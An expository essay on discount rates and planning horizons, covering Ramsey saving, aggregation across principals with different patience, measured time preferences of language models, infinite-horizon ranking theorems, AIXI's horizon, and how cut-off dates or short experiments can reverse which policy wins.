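Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the discount rate to the past as well as the future. A consistent exponential discounter who gives each year 5% less weight than the year before would have to value one life in 1600 above more than a billion lives in 2008. Discounting in both directions from the present avoids this conclusion, but the present moves, and a planner who keeps re-centring the weights on it no longer has one fixed ranking of years.

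The oldest objection to a zero discount rate is that it requires too much saving. Suppose capital earns 5% a year however much of it there is, and growth comes only from saving. With δ = 0, consumption should grow by 5%/η a year under the Ramsey rule. A society that saves a share s of its income grows by 5% × s, so the best share is 1/η. With η = 2 it should save half its income, well above what most countries save, and with η = 1 it should save everything and consume nothing. Raising δ to 2% lowers the best share for η = 2 from 50% to 30%.

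The example assumes that returns never fall. In Ramsey's own solution, saving declines as people approach what he called bliss, a level of comfort at which more goods would not make them better off. Those who reject pure time preference can also accept a limit on how much the present generation must sacrifice, which protects living people without making a famine in 2150 matter less than one today.

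Another reply appeals to the preferences of living people. Ramsey kept δ in his formulas partly because interest rates reflect the impatience of actual savers, and a plan for a society has to work with them. This seems right as a prediction of how people will save, but it is a weaker guide for public policy, because a person's impatience about their own holiday is little evidence of how much they think a stranger's life in 2150 should matter.

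Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive δ on other grounds, including the special duties people have to those close to them. They draw on the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who suggests that the living generation as a whole may favour the next one as a parent favours a child. Mogensen concedes that this favouritism depends on distance in the family tree rather than in time. Beard and Kaczmarek answer Parfit's point about the future poor by arguing that richer people living at the same time should carry the main responsibility for helping them. Making sacrifices for today's poor would have been a heavy burden for wealthy Victorians, and today's billionaires can do so far more easily.

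These replies give reasons to treat some future people differently, but they don't support a constant percentage that compounds forever. Kinship doesn't weaken by a fixed 2% a year, and the duty to help the poor depends on how rich other people are. A steady background risk does fit a constant rate, but plausible estimates of that risk are small. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves think accepting pure time preference probably wouldn't weaken the case for preventing human extinction.

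### Principals with different discount factors

An objective for a whole system often has to serve several people or institutions, called principals, who may differ in patience. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that no general method can combine their goals into one ordinary reward function while meeting a few mild conditions. Such a function gives each state and action a fixed score and discounts it at a single rate. The conditions are that the combined preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, do not change merely because time has passed, and rank two plans equally whenever every principal is indifferent between them.

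The proof compares plans that the first principal is indifferent between, so only the second principal's preferences can decide. To respect those preferences, the combined objective has to use the second principal's discount factor. Swapping the roles shows that it also has to use the first principal's, which is possible only if the two factors are equal.

Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The discounted rewards from work and play add up to 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working, and 3.18 for playing twice and then working. The best plan is therefore to play once and then work. But the agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever for a total of 1.00.

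Pitis fixes this by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the method multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. Once the agent has played for a step, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on scores 2.70, while one more round of play scores 2.68. The agent now sticks to its plan, but it has to store one extra number per objective.

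Strict commitment also lets the first period's preferences govern all later periods, which is awkward if the principals are successive generations. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which gradually replaces the inherited weights with current ones. In a test where preferences shifted over the first ten steps, strict commitment scored 3.20 for the first decision-maker and deciding afresh at every step scored 2.635. Slow replacement scored 3.105 and still let the later preferences take over eventually.

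In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) keep each principal's discount factor, calculate each principal's discounted payoff from the start date, and maximise the sum, instead of looking for a single reward function. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In the year they expand it, each pays $1 million instead of earning income, and earnings then rise to $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

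| Years before expanding | Alice's payoff, $ million | Bob's payoff, $ million | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but waiting two years gives the highest sum. To follow this strategy, the owner has to count the years, because the hotel is in the same state after two years as at the start, and an owner who recalculated from scratch each year would wait forever. Alice and Bob each discount exponentially, but their combined weight on future income falls by 50% in the first year, 44% in the second and 40% in the third, which is the pattern of hyperbolic discounting.

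The most patient principal's preferences dominate in the long run. Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles every year, so his preferences eventually matter only where she is indifferent. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a best strategy needs only the current state and a step counter, and that a computer can find one efficiently unless the discount factors are extremely close together. Without the counter, the best strategy can score lower, and finding it is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

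Adding up discounted payoffs favours patient principals. Alice's weights sum to 3 and Bob's to 1.5, so the same yearly income counts twice as much in total when it goes to her. Rescaling each principal's weights to sum to 1 would change the best plan from waiting two years to waiting three.

### Time preferences that nobody specified

People may ask a language model to run a shared system, or advise on one, without saying how much later years should count. The model's choices still imply some weighting of later years. Researchers have tried to measure this weighting by asking models the questions psychologists ask people, mostly whether they would choose a smaller sum of money now or a larger sum later.

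Studies of how language models discount the future disagree. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the hyperbolic formula to choices over delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than humans do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some multiple of it up to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the fit improved with model size. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no consistent pattern in most of the models it tested. A bigger premium for waiting should make the later payment more attractive and a longer delay should make it less so, but the fitted choices often did not show this.

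*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found models three to eight times less impatient than people on a standard 27-question test. The human discount rate, k, was about 0.013 per day, at which a reward loses half its value in 77 days. For the models, this would take between about eight and 20 months. That is still much less patient than the 5% a year common in energy planning, at which a reward takes 14 years to lose half its value.

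Instructions to value the future do not reliably make language models more patient. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then asked at which point in a list of eight choices they would first accept a later payment. The answers could imply discount factors from 0.62 (least patient) to 0.95 (most patient). Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both built to reason before answering, moved across most of that range. These two also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Some of the other models gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and some answered inconsistently on repeated trials.

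These models are now old, and a later test suggests that stronger ones follow a stated horizon better. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and told them when they would need the money. When that deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because it was following the order of the options. Several leading commercial models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, although the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

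Researchers can also change a model's time preference by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to this activity in Qwen3-4B, which raised its odds of favouring long-term answers over short-term ones to about 3.4 times their original value. Stronger settings degraded the model's writing. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to advice about taking money now or later, a kind of question not used to find the pattern.

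All of these tests concern one person's money, so a model's answers about $1,000 may not predict how it would weigh a town's water supply in 30 years. But the tests show that leaving the weights unstated is risky, because the implied weights vary with the model, the wording and even the order of the options.

### An energy reserve run down by its own users

Researchers can also study implied time weights by watching how models use a stock of some resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one language model play households that share an energy reserve. Each agent had to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted. The researchers warned the agents in the prompt that heavy use could reduce the reserve's later supply, but didn't ask them to preserve it. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know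 that a run lasted 24 rounds.

The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand fixed and varied the speed of regrowth. When regrowth could cover demand, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve at or very near half full. When demand exceeded peak regrowth by 20%, 29 of 30 groups practically emptied it. Between 93% and 99% of the resulting supply shortfall came in the second half of the run, so it affected the same agents that had overdrawn the reserve.

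Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks to judge whether this was avoidable. In one, a single planner chooses a policy for the whole group, while in the other, called open access, each household looks after only itself. They varied γ, the weight on later service, only in these calculations and did not give it to the language models.

With demand 20% above peak regrowth, the planner preserves the reserve at both γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.90. Under open access, households preserve it at γ = 0.94 and above but deplete it at 0.90. Those two values correspond to effective horizons of 17 and 10 rounds, so a fairly small drop in patience can empty the reserve. Patience matters more under open access because a household that draws an extra unit gets all of the benefit and bears only part of the later loss.

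The language models' reserves ended up resembling those under open access with a γ of 0.90 to 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't conclude that the models have such a discount factor internally. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same decline. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%, which suggests that impatience wasn't its main problem. The extra effort made no clear difference to the other two models.

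## Why an unlimited horizon is not a neutral choice

Setting every time weight to 1 and never stopping the count leaves an optimiser unable to rank policies in most cases, and the ways of restoring a ranking introduce other judgements about time. A cut-off date removes the far future from the score, and a discount factor reduces its weight. Someone who objects to both might propose an unlimited, equally weighted horizon because it seems to favour no period over another.

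### Totals that tie at infinity

Call the series of readings that a policy produces, one per year, its stream. Suppose policy A gives the lake villages a welfare of 2 every year and policy B gives them 1:

A: 2, 2, 2, 2, …

B: 1, 1, 1, 1, …

After T years, A's total is 2T and B's is T, so A leads by a growing margin. Without a last year, both totals are infinite and A no longer scores higher. B would tie with A even if B's first thousand years were all zeros. An undiscounted total can be used to distinguish a living lake from a dead one, because a stream that drops to zero for good has a finite total, but not to rank the policies that keep the lake alive.

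Totals can also be minus infinity. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2025) models a family line in which each generation adds to the total if its consumption is above a threshold and subtracts from it if below. In one undiscounted case, output rises by 0.992% when capital rises by 1%, and the total over endless generations is plus infinity. If output rises by 0.991% instead, the total is minus infinity and the best horizon is 117 generations. Nobody could measure a real economy precisely enough to know which case applied.

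### Comparing running totals

One solution is to compare running totals. Under the overtaking criterion, which the economists Atsumi and von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965, a stream is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is never lower. The criterion therefore ranks A above B.

As Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, explains, the criterion leaves some pairs unranked. Take two fishing schedules:

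X: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

Y: 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

The running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 for X and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 for Y. The lead changes every year, so there is no year after which either X or Y stays ahead.

Overtaking also retains some impatience. It ranks stream A (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above stream B (0, 1, 0, 1, …), although B only swaps the years within each pair. Treating A and B as equally good causes a different problem. Swapping just the first two years of A gives stream C (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which should then be as good as both A and B. B and C both begin with 0. If deleting a shared first year never changes a ranking, then what remains of C, stream D (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), must be as good as what remains of B, which is A. D must therefore also be as good as B, even though it is better than B in year one and the same in every other year.

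*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no numerical score can reproduce the overtaking ranking, so an optimiser that maximises a single number can't use that ranking.

### The long-run average

Dividing the total by the number of years and letting that number grow does give a score, 2 for policy A and 1 for policy B. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that this average ignores anything gained in a finite time. In the common-pool game, a group could keep the pool nearly empty for a thousand rounds, let it recover and then hold back forever. Its average catch would still be 2 per agent, the same as if it had held back from the start. Maximising the average therefore never favours beginning the recovery now over beginning it a century later.

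Some reward streams have no long-run average. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of one good period, then two bad, four good, eight bad and so on. Each run is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the share of good periods keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, and the average never settles.

### Blackwell optimality

The mathematician David Blackwell proposed a more selective test in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it has the highest discounted total for every γ between that threshold and 1. When all agents in the common-pool game act alike, holding back beats stripping the pool for every γ above 1/2, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

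Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. Each policy's discounted total is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between any two policies' totals. That difference is either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many policies and starting states, the rankings stop changing above some value of γ less than 1, and whichever policy is best just above that value stays best as γ approaches 1.

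Without the finite-state, finite-action condition, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. For example, if the planner in the common-pool game can send any fraction of the agents to harvest intensively, the best share to leave in the water keeps rising with γ. No policy stays best as γ approaches 1, so none is Blackwell-optimal.

Blackwell optimality prefers earlier rewards only as a tie-breaker. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this tie-breaker to train language models to give short, correct answers. Without discounting, two methods that always solve a problem score the same, but a discount factor γ just below 1 favours the shorter one. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that if γ is too close to 1, a computer's limited precision may prevent it from distinguishing policies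 that differ only on the tie-breaker.

The objection that zero discounting demands too much saving also applies to overtaking and Blackwell optimality, which favour any one-off sacrifice that brings a permanent gain. Giving up 1,000 units now for one extra unit every year afterwards raises the discounted total when the discount factor γ exceeds 1000/1001, and Blackwell optimality compares policies as γ approaches 1.

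### What no ranking can do

Economists have tried to find out whether some better ranking is still waiting for someone to discover it. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple conditions imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. Lauwers sets out Koopmans' later version, from 1972, which covers complete rankings of all bounded streams. It has five conditions:

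- Continuity: small changes in every period cannot make a stream jump in the ranking.
- Sensitivity: for at least one stream, changing the first period alone makes it better or worse.
- Independence: the ranking of options for the first period, for the first two periods, or for everything after the first does not depend on what happens in the other periods.
- Stationarity: deleting a first period that two streams share does not change their order.
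- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as good in every period ranks at least as high.

Any ranking that meets all five conditions is a discounted sum with a factor strictly between 0 and 1, so the factor can be 0.9999 but not 1.

*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) starts from equal treatment of generations. Finite anonymity requires that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves a stream equally good. Strong Pareto requires that raising welfare in one period and lowering it in none makes a stream better. When welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete ranking of streams satisfies both conditions and continuity.

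Giving up continuity, a technical condition, isn't enough if the planner still wants a numerical score. Basu and Mitra showed in 2003 that no such score satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if every year is simply good (1) or bad (0).

Suppose a score for endless streams of good and bad years rose whenever a bad year became good and stayed the same whenever two years swapped places. We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and, for each real number p between 0 and 1, build a stream in which year n is good if the nth fraction is below p. Turning one bad year in this stream into a good one raises the score, and the old and new scores mark the ends of an interval. For any larger number q, the stream has infinitely many more good years. The improved year can swap places with one of those, so the stream for q must score above the whole interval for p. Each real number p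 therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval also contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. There are far fewer, so no such score exists.

Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking without a score exists. But his proof relies on the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory that can establish that something exists without providing a way to construct it. Lauwers and Zame later showed that nobody can write down a complete ranking that treats generations equally and responds to improvements, even if years are only good or bad and the ranking has to respond only when infinitely many years improve. Any explicit rule must therefore lack at least one of these properties. Overtaking is incomplete, discounting treats generations unequally, and the long-run average doesn't respond to many improvements.

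Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, consider a weaker condition, under which a numerical score must rise whenever no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. They found that a score can meet this condition and treat generations equally if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, which continue without end in both directions. This allows levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, but rules out a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

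One possible score for streams of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on ranks a stream higher if it has fewer periods at the lowest level, breaks ties by the second lowest level, and so on. The comparison stops at the first level that occurs infinitely often. A society that spends one year in a million at level 1 and the rest at level 100 therefore ties with one that spends every year at level 1.

### Chichilnisky's compromise

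Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, requires instead that neither the present nor the future "dictates" the ranking. The present dictates if, whenever one stream ranks above another, there is a date after which no change to either stream could reverse their order. Discounted sums have this property. The future dictates if the far end of the streams always determines the ranking, as it does with the long-run average.

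Adding continuity and independence leads to scores of the form

C(x) = Σ λ_t x_t + φ(x),

where x_t is welfare in period t, the weights λ_t are positive and have a finite sum, and φ depends only on the far future. A simple case is a discounted total plus some multiple of the level at which the stream settles.

A forest example from Lauwers shows the effect of the second term. Cutting at a sustainable rate gives every generation a welfare of 0.25. Alternatively, the first n generations can live on 0.1 while the forest expands, the next n can fell it and have a welfare of 1, and everyone afterwards gets nothing. If we scale the discounted total so that a constant stream scores its own level, sustainable cutting scores 0.25 and felling scores 0.1 + 0.9b − b², where b = γⁿ. Felling can therefore score higher, with a maximum of 0.3025 at b = 0.45.

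A more patient planner still fells the forest, but later. The best n is about 80 generations at γ = 0.99 and about 800 at γ = 0.999. If the planner adds c times the final level to the score, sustainable cutting scores 0.25 + 0.25c and felling still scores 0.3025, so the forest survives when c is above 0.21.

The compromise violates stationarity, so the ranking of two plans that share their first year can change once that year is over. For streams that never settle, nobody can give an explicit formula for φ. Lauwers suggests limiting the rule to streams that do settle, or replacing φ with the lowest level that a stream keeps returning to.

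A best plan may not exist either. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total in the common-pool game is highest when the pool stays 97.1% full, but the long-run catch is highest when it is completely full. A planner who cares about both should keep the pool at 97.1% for a while and then let it refill. Waiting another round to refill always raises the discounted total without changing the long-run catch, but never refilling loses the long-run gain.

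### When waiting always pays a little more

Hutter gives a simpler case of endless postponement. An agent can act only once, and acting in period k earns a reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 0 in period 1, 1/2 in period 2, 2/3 in period 3, and so on towards 1. If the last period is m, the agent should act in period m. Without a last period, acting one period later always earns more, so no period is best, and an agent that always takes the better option waits forever and gets nothing.

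With discounting, there is a best time to act, and it depends on γ. Waiting from period k to k + 1 is worthwhile as long as k² is less than the effective horizon, so the best time is period 5 at γ = 0.95 and period 32 at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, that time gets later without limit.

Resources can behave the same way. Dutta (1991) describes someone who has a cake that never spoils and prefers to spread consumption evenly. With T days, the best plan is to eat 1/T of the cake each day. As T grows, the daily slice shrinks to nothing, but eating nothing forever is clearly not the best plan for an endless future. Even under the overtaking criterion, no plan is best. Koopmans met a related problem in a growth model, in a paper in *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*. In one case that gives weight to population size, delaying the reward for an early sacrifice still further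 always raises utility.

### The horizon in AIXI

Hutter came to these problems through AIXI, his formal model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence.

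In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the AIXI model. AIXI can learn from experience how its environment behaves, but not how much a reward in step 10,000 should count, because that is part of its goal. Someone has to specify a lifetime for the agent or a set of weights for its rewards.

A system's lifetime could serve as its horizon if it were known, but people often decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs. A constant chance of survival per step justifies a discount factor, but this introduces a new time scale, the effective horizon. Removing the limit can make the agent "lazy", in Hutter's word. Suppose that k days of work in a row earn k² days of holiday, and only holidays are rewarded. An agent that lives 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100, and one that lives 10,100 days should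 work for 100 and rest for 10,000. An immortal agent can always improve its plan by working longer first, so it puts off resting forever and its total reward is zero. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would have earned it a reward on two days out of three.

A moving horizon can fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent from the postponement example looks only two periods ahead. In period k, acting gives a reward of (k − 1)/k and waiting one more period gives k/(k + 1), so the agent plans to act in the next period. It makes the same comparison every period and therefore never acts, even though a two-round window protected the common pool from end effects.

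Hutter also considers weights tied to fixed dates, such as 1/(k(k + 1)) for period k. At any period k, half of the remaining weight lies in the next k periods. The agent therefore looks further ahead as it ages, but this doesn't lead it to revise its earlier plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a related scheme on an AIXI-type agent that already knew its environment. The growing horizon changed the time at which the agent collected distant rewards, while hyperbolic discounting could make it procrastinate.

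This avoids a fixed time scale, but someone still has to decide when the clock starts and how fast the horizon grows with age. Hutter prefers to weight each date by the length of the shortest program that describes it, which makes the horizon grow faster than any computable function. He is unsure whether the choice of horizon is central to planning in any AI system or hardly matters as long as the horizon is long enough.

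### The planners' answer

Sukhamoy Chakravarty, who worked on the theory of development planning, accepted the theoretical case for an infinite horizon, but for applied work he recommended a finite plan with a required stock of capital at the end. *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan* (Dutta, 1991) attributes this recommendation to political considerations and to how little anyone knows about technology and preferences in the distant future.

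The required stock stands in for everyone after the last year, but the planner has to choose both a date and a stock. Dutta objects that any date is arbitrary, and that there is no logical way to choose the best one without going back to the infinite-horizon problem.

Chakravarty's approach is easier to defend if the first few years of the plan barely depend on its end date. William Brock proved in 1971 that this holds in an economy with a single good and no increasing returns, provided that the horizon is long enough. Dutta points out that nobody had a general result on how long the horizon must be. The theorem would be of little use if the first three periods became insensitive to the end date only in plans of three million periods.

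With more than one good, the best first decision can depend on exactly when a plan ends, even if the plan is very long. In one of Dutta's examples, a planner can exchange two goods one for one, but only at the start. People value the first good only in odd periods and the second only in even periods, and a unit is worth more in each period than in the one before. The best plan therefore puts everything into whichever good people value in the final period, so adding a single period reverses the first decision.

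## Why a different horizon can change which policy wins

A badly chosen cut-off date or discount factor does harm only if it changes which policy wins. A ranking reversal occurs when changing only the time weights changes which of two policies scores higher. Whether one can happen depends on how the two policies' readings differ from period to period.

### The difference stream

For two policies, A and B, let d_t be A's reading in period t minus B's. The list of these differences is the difference stream. A scores higher than B when Σ w_t · d_t is positive, so the time weights w_t affect the ranking only through the difference stream.

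With a cut-off date T, the sum is a running total,

D_T = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T,

and A wins if it is positive. With a discount factor the sum is Σ γ^t · d_t, a polynomial in γ, and A wins at the values of γ that make it positive. The ranking can change only where the polynomial equals zero and the policies tie. A rule that René Descartes published in 1637 limits the number of ties: a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its list of coefficients has changes of sign. If d_t starts negative and later turns positive for good, there is at most one reversal, and if it never changes sign there is none.

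Suppose the lake villages can either fish moderately for an income of 10 every year (policy A), or fish hard in the first year for 16 and then earn 8 a year from a depleted stock (policy B). The difference stream, A minus B, is −6, +2, +2, +2 and so on.

| Cut-off date | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | B |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | B |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
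| 5 | 50 | 48 | A |
| 10 | 100 | 88 | A |

Without a cut-off, A's discounted lead has the same sign as −6 + 2γ/(1 − γ), which is zero at γ = 0.75. B wins below that value and A wins above it. This γ gives an effective horizon of four periods, the same as the cut-off date at which the two policies tie. The effective horizon and the tie date always match when a constant gain follows a single loss, but they need not match for other patterns. Adding a cut-off to the discount factor raises the γ that A needs to win. If the count stops after five periods, A needs a γ above about 0.89.

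### When more patience reverses the ranking twice

As a planner becomes more patient, its choice between two policies can reverse more than once. This doesn't happen with the lake, where more patience always favours the long-term option, but it can happen with a quarry. Suppose the quarry costs 76 to open, earns 175 a year later and costs 100 to clean up the year after that. Compared with leaving the hill alone, the difference stream is −76, +175, −100, which changes sign twice, so there can be two reversals. The polynomial −76 + 175γ − 100γ² is zero at γ = 0.80 and γ = 0.95 and positive only in between, so the planner prefers to open the quarry only when γ is between those values.

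A planner who discounts at 30% a year would leave the hill alone, because the quarry's income comes too late to cover the opening cost. At 10% the quarry is worth opening. At 3% it isn't, because the later clean-up counts at nearly its full cost. Whether the quarry is the long-term option or the short-sighted one therefore depends on the discount rate. The quarry's score peaks at only about 0.56, at γ = 0.875, but an optimiser that picks the higher score will choose the quarry however small its lead.

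Cut-off dates produce the same pattern. The quarry's running total is −76 after one year, +99 after two and −1 from the third year on. The link between the two methods is exact, because

Σ γ^t · d_t = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^T · D_T.

A discounted score is therefore a weighted average of the results at every possible cut-off date, with less weight on later dates. For an impatient planner, most of the weight falls on the −76. For a very patient one, the endless run of −1s outweighs everything else. The +99 has enough weight to determine the outcome only when the planner's patience is between these extremes.

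### Experiments that end before people respond

Real planners seldom know the difference stream in advance, so they have to estimate it, often from an experiment. An experiment that runs for T periods shows at most the first T differences. If a company acts on the result without estimating the later differences, T becomes its cut-off date, even if it cares about the next 20 years.

Companies routinely run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. A version with more ads can raise revenue at once, but users also learn from the ads they see. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, developed a way to measure this learning in Google's search results. Users became more or less inclined to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, judged by relevance and by the page behind the link. Hohnhold and O'Brien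 call a fall in this inclination ads blindness. They also built a model that predicts the long-term effect from early measurements, so that Google wouldn't have to wait for it to appear in each experiment. This work led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by 50%.

In a later experiment on Pandora, a music streaming service, Huang and colleagues varied the number of audio ads over 21 months. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports that listening fell as ads increased, and that the measured sensitivity was three times what a one-month experiment would have found. A difference that large can reverse a decision. Suppose extra ads raise revenue per hour of listening by 10%, and listening falls by 4% in the first month but by 12% eventually. Revenue is then up 5.6% at the end of a one-month test but down 3.2% in the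 long run.

Other experiments found that users responded only slightly, or in the opposite direction. Sahni and Zhang compared two versions of a search engine, one with 17% fewer ads, and found that users who saw more ads were more satisfied. Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads since 2013. In 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,166 people, some from this group and some not, whether they would give up Facebook for a month for cash, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. The median price was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and the study would probably have detected one of $3.18 or more.

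Several of those researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. The survey included only people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because of the ads. But an independent experiment also found that users barely respond to the number of ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. The extension hid 82% of the ads for one group, whose active time rose by only 6% over six weeks. The effect on a broader index of engagement was just as small after 19 weeks, so in this case a longer test would have led to much the same decision as a short one.

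These results contradict Google's less directly than they may seem to, because the Facebook studies measured how long people stayed and how much they valued the site, whereas Hohnhold and O'Brien measured clicks on ads. A person can stay on a site while ignoring its ads. Both lines of work agree on ad quality. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also replaced the ads shown to another group of users with ads meant for other people, and that group's active time fell by 13% in the long run. People seem to adapt slowly to poor ads, while the number of ads matters a lot on some services and very little on others. A company can't tell which kind of service it runs without extending at least some of its tests.

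### Taxes judged before workers have adjusted

An automated planner can make the same mistake as a company that runs a short test. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tax simulation similar to the one in *The AI Economist*, but with language models as both the planner and the workers. Each worker had a skill level drawn from US census data and chose how many hours to work. The planner set tax rates at the start of each tax year, using the record of how welfare had changed under earlier rates. The planner's stated objective was total welfare over the whole run, without discounting.

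Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year. They report welfare as a percentage of the Stackelberg optimum, the highest welfare a planner can achieve when it sets tax rates first and workers then respond as well as they can.

| Steps per tax year | Steps in the whole run | Welfare, % of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3 |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9 |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9 |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0 |
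| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0 |

(The paper's prose gives the two shortest lengths as 5 and 10 steps instead of 8 and 16.)

After a change in tax rates, workers needed up to 120 steps to settle on new working hours. An eight-step year ended while they were still adjusting, so the planner was comparing tax schedules by their first effects. A schedule that does well once people have adapted can lose to one that causes less disruption at the start.

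The runs with short tax years were also much shorter overall, but a lack of attempts can't explain their low scores. The planner gets one attempt per tax year, and a run of 310 steps with eight-step years still allows 38 full years. The run with 256-step years had only 23 and reached 90%. The planner with short years did, however, have far fewer observations in total.

Lengthening the objective would not have helped here, because it already covered the whole run. The planner judged policies on evidence from too short a period. Anyone checking such a system needs to know both how long it waits before judging a policy and what period its objective covers.

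### Votes weighted towards the voter's later years

A language model can also supply the difference stream by forecasting what a policy would do for someone. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how applying time weights to such forecasts changes which policies the model endorses. The title refers to an old distinction in political theory between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interest.

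The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a proposal. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be under a "yes" and under a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. A formula then combined the estimates:

U(α) = u_0 + α·u_1 + α²·u_2 + … + α⁵·u_5.

The vote went to the option with the higher total. The weight α is a discount factor for five-year steps, so an α of 0.5 corresponds to an annual factor of about 0.87. Even at α = 1, the formula excludes everything after year 30. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term score for each option. In both versions, changing the weights can change a vote only if the model predicts that "yes" will be better for the person at some times and "no" at others.

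The four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view, without reference to a voter. On ten proposals that divide experts, such as a higher minimum wage, GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% of the time as a trustee with most of the weight on the long term. The other three models shifted in the same direction by 10 to 15 percentage points. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

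The shift varied by voter group. Agreement with the model's own view on the contested proposals rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, and only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

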